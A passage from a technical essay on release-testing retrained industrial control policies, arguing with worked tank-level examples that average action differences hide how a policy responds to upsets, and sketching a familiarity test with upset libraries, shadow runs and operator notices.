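An experiment like that needs to define when a new policy "acts much like" the old one, and so does a plant that penalizes departures from its old controller or trains for consistency between runs. The usual measure is the average difference between two policies' actions over the states they normally visit. Upsets are rare, so they barely affect this average, but operators most need the controller to behave as they expect during upsets.

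### A tank after an upset

In an invented example, a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a target level by adjusting a drain every five minutes. When the level is x centimeters above target, the old policy lowers it by half of x at each step, and a retrained policy lowers it by a fifth:

old action = 0.5x

new action = 0.2x

In normal running, the deviation x is near 0.5 cm. The old policy lowers the level by 0.25 cm and the new one by 0.10 cm, a difference of 0.15 cm. If an upset pushes the level to 10 cm above target, the old policy lowers it by 5 cm and the new one by 2 cm, an immediate difference of 3 cm. The table shows the level after this upset. The last column is for a policy that removes half of the deviation, as the old one does, but uses the reading from five minutes earlier.

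| Minutes after the upset | Old policy | New policy | Old policy with a delayed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 5 | 5 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 2.5 cm | 6.4 cm | 5 cm |
| 15 | 1.3 cm | 5.1 cm | 0 cm |
| 20 | 0.6 cm | 4.1 cm | −2.5 cm |
| 25 | 0.3 cm | 3.3 cm | −2.5 cm |

After 25 minutes, an operator who knows the old policy expects the level to be almost back at target. With the new policy, it is still 3.3 cm too high, and the operator may suspect a blocked drain and step in, even though the policy would have returned the level to target. The delayed policy overshoots the target, but it takes exactly the same actions as the old policy while the level holds steady at 0.5 cm.

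The average over a year hides all of this because a two-hour upset accounts for only 24 of the year's 105,120 decisions. In the states the new policy visits, its actions differ from the old policy's by 0.1501 cm on average. If it matched the old policy perfectly during the upset, the average would be 0.1500 cm. If it did nothing and left the level at 10 cm for two hours, the average would be 0.1511 cm. A limit on the average is therefore not a realistic way to tell these cases apart.

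The formal definition of behavioral consistency that Hussing and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it averages over the states that trained policies visit. Those states also depend on the training method, so the scores of two methods may describe different conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing learned agents, states that a metric doesn't identify a property if two policies can get the same score and still differ in that property. By that standard, average action difference doesn't identify how long the tank takes to recover.

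One remedy is to give upsets more weight. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests process controllers on a mixture of 70% normal and 30% stressful scenarios. With those weights, the average difference between the tank policies' first actions would be about 1 cm instead of 0.15 cm. Another remedy is to look for the largest difference. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes a method for bounding the difference between two neural networks' outputs over a chosen region of inputs. For levels within 10 cm of target, the tightest bound for the old and new tank policies would be 3 cm. Both would reveal the large difference in first actions, but they compare only single actions, and operators watch what happens over the next half hour.

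### Differences that grow or disappear in a feedback loop

Each action changes the state that the next action responds to, so small differences can build up. Suppose two policies' actions differ by 0.1 cm at every step, and the plant and controller together multiply any existing gap between the two levels by a factor a:

next gap = a × gap + 0.1

The gap never exceeds 0.5 cm if a is 0.8, but it reaches 8.8 cm after 24 steps, or two hours, if a is 1.1. The actions differ by the same amount in both cases, so comparing actions alone can't show which case applies to a plant.

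Feedback can also lead different policies to take the same actions. Suppose a steady inflow raises the tank level by 0.25 cm every five minutes, and the old policy holds the level at 0.5 cm by removing that amount. The new policy removes a fifth of the level every five minutes, so the level rises to 1.25 cm, where a fifth equals 0.25 cm. An engineer comparing the two policies' drain records from then on would find no difference, but the operator would see the level 0.75 cm higher than before.

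JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* reproduces textbook examples of both effects from a book by Åström and Murray. One system responds to a change in its input over about a second. A second is identical except for two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. On their own, the two respond to a sudden input in nearly the same way. When each system's output feeds back into its input, the first settles within a few hundredths of a second, but the second oscillates more and more widely. A third system's output grows without limit on its own, but in a feedback loop the system behaves almost exactly like the first. *Control Theory Tutorial* makes the general point that systems can respond differently by themselves and very similarly under feedback. These examples are models of equipment, but a small delay in a policy can have the same effect, as it did in the tank.

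In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that, in some problems, any smooth, deterministic policy trained to copy an expert's recorded actions makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its average error on the expert's recorded states. This holds even when disturbances die out quickly, both in the system alone and under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished using the recorded data. The expert for each system would destabilize the other, so a policy that copies the data closely will destabilize one of them.

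This is a worst case, and a retrained controller isn't usually a copy of the old one. But it shows that close agreement on logged states can't guarantee similar behavior in operation. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary copying avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread widely enough. A plant should therefore compare policies on records that include startups, trials and past faults as well as routine operation.

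Logged data can sometimes substitute for data from a policy's own runs. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) calculates an adjustment to a robot's control strength by feeding recorded observations to a fixed policy. Repeating the calculation with data from the policy's own runs changed the adjustment by at most 0.05, and the robot succeeded about as often. However, the adjustment is only one number per task, and an operator knows much more than that about a controller.

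A change in the order in which equipment switches on is even easier to miss. Suppose the old policy starts a condenser-water pump five minutes before a chiller, and the new one starts the chiller first. If the plant starts up once a day, the policies disagree in only one step daily. But a chiller without water flow normally trips its own protection, so operators would face an alarm every morning.

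### The cooling project's unit tests

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator for rehearsing upsets, so they relied on the few dozen known relationships mentioned earlier. Experts in heating and cooling suggested these relationships, and the developers checked each one against historical data from similar conditions.

For each test, they took a recorded state, changed one action, kept everything else fixed and compared the change that the model predicted with the expected one. They then combined the tests into the score that mainly decided whether to deploy a model:

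score = average over relationships of (average error in the predicted change / normal size of the change)

A lower score is better. These tests showed that the early network was insensitive to its settings. Ordinary prediction error had not revealed this because the old rules rarely varied those settings. In some cases, the developers accepted a higher prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to actions.

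Because the score measures agreement with engineers' expectations, two models that behave quite differently can get the same score. In the earlier humid-afternoon example, each extra degree of condenser-water temperature saved 5 kW in the tower and added 5 kW in the chiller, so total power should not change. Suppose Monday's model predicts that an extra degree adds 0.5 kW and Tuesday's predicts that it saves 0.5 kW. Both are off by 0.5 kW, so they get the same score. But Monday's model would keep lowering the setpoint and Tuesday's would keep raising it, until each reached a limit or another drawback outweighed the predicted saving.

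Developers could reuse most of this test to measure change between versions by replacing the expected change with the previous model's prediction. In the example, the error would be 1 kW per degree, twice either model's error against the engineers' expectation. Because of near-ties, developers would still need to compare the settings that the two versions choose.

### What recent release tests check

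No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how an updated plant policy and its predecessor respond to upsets. The closest tests check for lower reward, unsafe behavior or poor performance. Even basic checks are uncommon. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) finds that few methods validate a model's performance in real time after updating it.

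*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned policy with a learned "challenger" started from the same state, and flags a fault if the challenger earns more reward. To save computation, the method trains the challenger on records from earlier safety tests. It found an average of 2,518 faults per task on five simulated tasks. It would not flag a new policy that earned the same reward in an unfamiliar way.

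Jang and colleagues' method assesses whether a process-control policy is safe enough to release. It approves the policy, rejects it or leaves it undecided, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. To save simulation time, it concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. Jang and colleagues tested it on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 21 built-in disturbances. About 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method's rate rose to 19.4% when conditions differed by 30% from those it assumed.

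Slow recovery lowers a policy's safety score only slightly. The tank's level gets within 1 cm of target in 4 steps under the old policy and 11 under the new one. In a 480-step test like the paper mill's, the extra seven steps would lower the score by about 0.003. The passing score is 0.8, so a policy could easily pass even if its slower recovery surprised its operators.

The nearest example for retuned predictive controllers, which plan ahead using a model of the plant, is *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated a district heating network and summarized each 12-hour window by the mean and variance of four quantities: efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. They calculated how far each window was from 35 days of acceptable operation, allowing for how the eight numbers normally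 vary together. If the distance stayed above 15.51 for three days, the software adjusted the controller, and if that failed, it refitted the plant model. The threshold should include 95% of acceptable windows if the data follow a normal distribution, which Mallick and colleagues say is only roughly true.

This method compares a controller with a record of past behavior, so a plant could adapt it to measure familiarity. The eight numbers wouldn't suit this purpose, because a 12-hour average can hide a 30-minute recovery, but Mallick and colleagues mention settling time and overshoot as possible features for faster controllers. If settling time is the only feature, the distance is the squared difference between the new settling time and the old average, divided by the old variance. If the old tank policy's settling time averages 4 steps with a standard deviation of 1, the new policy's 11 steps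 give a distance of 49, far above the 95% threshold of 3.84 for a single feature.

### A release test for familiarity

A plant could build a suitable test from these parts. Engineers would first list the responses that the update should leave unchanged. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments* (2025) similarly defines regression testing for ordinary software as a check that functions whose specification hasn't changed still behave the same. If engineers retrained the tank policy to act more gently, slower recovery would be intended, but operators would still need to know about it.

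Next, engineers would replay recorded states through both policies and sort the differences by operating condition. One extra training run could help show which differences come from chance. Replay shows only each policy's next action in each state, so engineers would also need to simulate what follows.

A test library would contain upsets such as a failed pump, a stuck sensor or a sudden rise in load. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) store each test as a starting state and a number that fixes all later chance events, so that every policy faces the same conditions. Those conditions can't be repeated exactly in a working plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that starting states differed between runs in a live trial on a factory's energy system, which made the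 results hard to compare.

Betten and colleagues keep only tests that at least one policy can pass, and prefer those that most policies fail. A familiarity test should also include upsets that every policy survives, because all three tank policies would survive their upsets. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025), each simulated run begins with 40 unrecorded steps at a random target, so the controller is already operating when the test starts. If engineers draw 59 upsets at random and none produces a large difference, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such upsets would.

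For each upset, the software would compare the direction of the first response, the size of the largest action, the time to recover and the order in which equipment switches. It should run both policies afresh on the same version of the simulator instead of comparing the new policy with stored results, because changes to the test software can alter results even when the model stays the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged video model on 506 pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, with four settings per pair. Fixing an error in the test software moved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but changed the outcome for 11 pairs. A deliberate change to the scoring raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 outcomes, 114 of them for the worse. Huo and colleagues treat a changed outcome as a reason to investigate, not as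 proof of a fault, and the same approach suits an unfamiliar response from a controller.

The simulator's accuracy limits what engineers can conclude. *Retrofitting centralized air compressor stations with end-use-aware predictive set-pressure control* (2026) uses a simulator that agrees with measured pressures to within 5–8 kPa, but still leaves some questions to plant trials. Running both policies on the same simulator cancels some of its errors, but not those that affect one policy more than the other.

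The new policy would then run in shadow on live data. This can reveal sensor problems that are absent from the simulator, but it can't show how the plant would behave under the new policy. In the tank with a steady inflow, a shadow run would show the new policy removing 0.10 cm per step, but once in control it would settle at 0.25 cm. *LC-Opt* (2025), which covers liquid cooling for data centers, therefore adds a stage of limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment after the shadow run. The phone calls from operators at Yokkaichi after six months of reviewing recommendations suggest that this last stage matters.

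Finally, operators would get a list of differences above set limits. The table illustrates this with the two tank policies. In the stuck-sensor test, the true level starts on target but the sensor reads 2 cm too high, so the controller slowly drains the tank.

| Test | Old policy | New policy | Limit on the difference | Report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of normal running: average action | 0.25 cm | 0.10 cm | 0.2 cm | No |
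| Level 10 cm too high: direction of first action | Down | Down | Any change | No |
| Level 10 cm too high: largest action | 5 cm | 2 cm | 1 cm | Yes |
| Level 10 cm too high: time to get within 1 cm | 20 min | 55 min | 10 min | Yes |
| Sensor stuck: time until level is 10 cm too low | 50 min | 125 min | 10 min | Yes |

The notice could read: "After a high level, the controller now takes about an hour to recover, up from 20 minutes. If the level sensor sticks, you have about two hours to act, up from 50 minutes." Operators need to know about both changes, even though the second is an improvement. The notice could include short clips of the largest differences, like those Amitai and Amir tested.

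The limits in the table are guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how large a difference must be before plant operators notice it. A plant could measure this by showing operators pairs of simulated responses and asking whether both came from the controller they know.

### What each approach would need from the test

A plant that retrains every night needs a test that finishes before the morning shift and produces a notice people will read. Testing 50 upsets on six measures makes 300 comparisons. If 1% exceed their limits for trivial reasons, operators get three pointless warnings every morning. Each operator's notice should compare the new policy with the version that operator last used, since someone back from two weeks' leave has missed 14 updates.

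If updates are rare, the plant has time for a larger library and a longer shadow period, and can include the results in its management-of-change review. It should also retest its frozen policy on a simulator fitted to the plant's current condition. For example, if deposits cut the effect of the tank's drain by a fifth, the frozen policy removes only 40% of the deviation per step, and 0.8 cm remains after 25 minutes instead of 0.3 cm.

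A penalty for departing from the old controller should be tested on upsets that were not used in training. Otherwise, a good result could just mean that the policy had learned to imitate the old one in those cases. If the penalty uses two anchors, the test should too. The results could also help improve the penalty. If operators mostly notice recovery time, training should penalize changes in simulated recovery time as well as in individual actions.

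To test training that aims to reach the same policy each time, engineers would need to train perhaps five policies, run them all through the library and look at the largest difference among the ten pairs. Comparing one new policy with one old one isn't enough, because the plant could end up replacing any of the five with any other. It is also unknown whether policies trained with QED respond alike to a failed pump or a stuck sensor.
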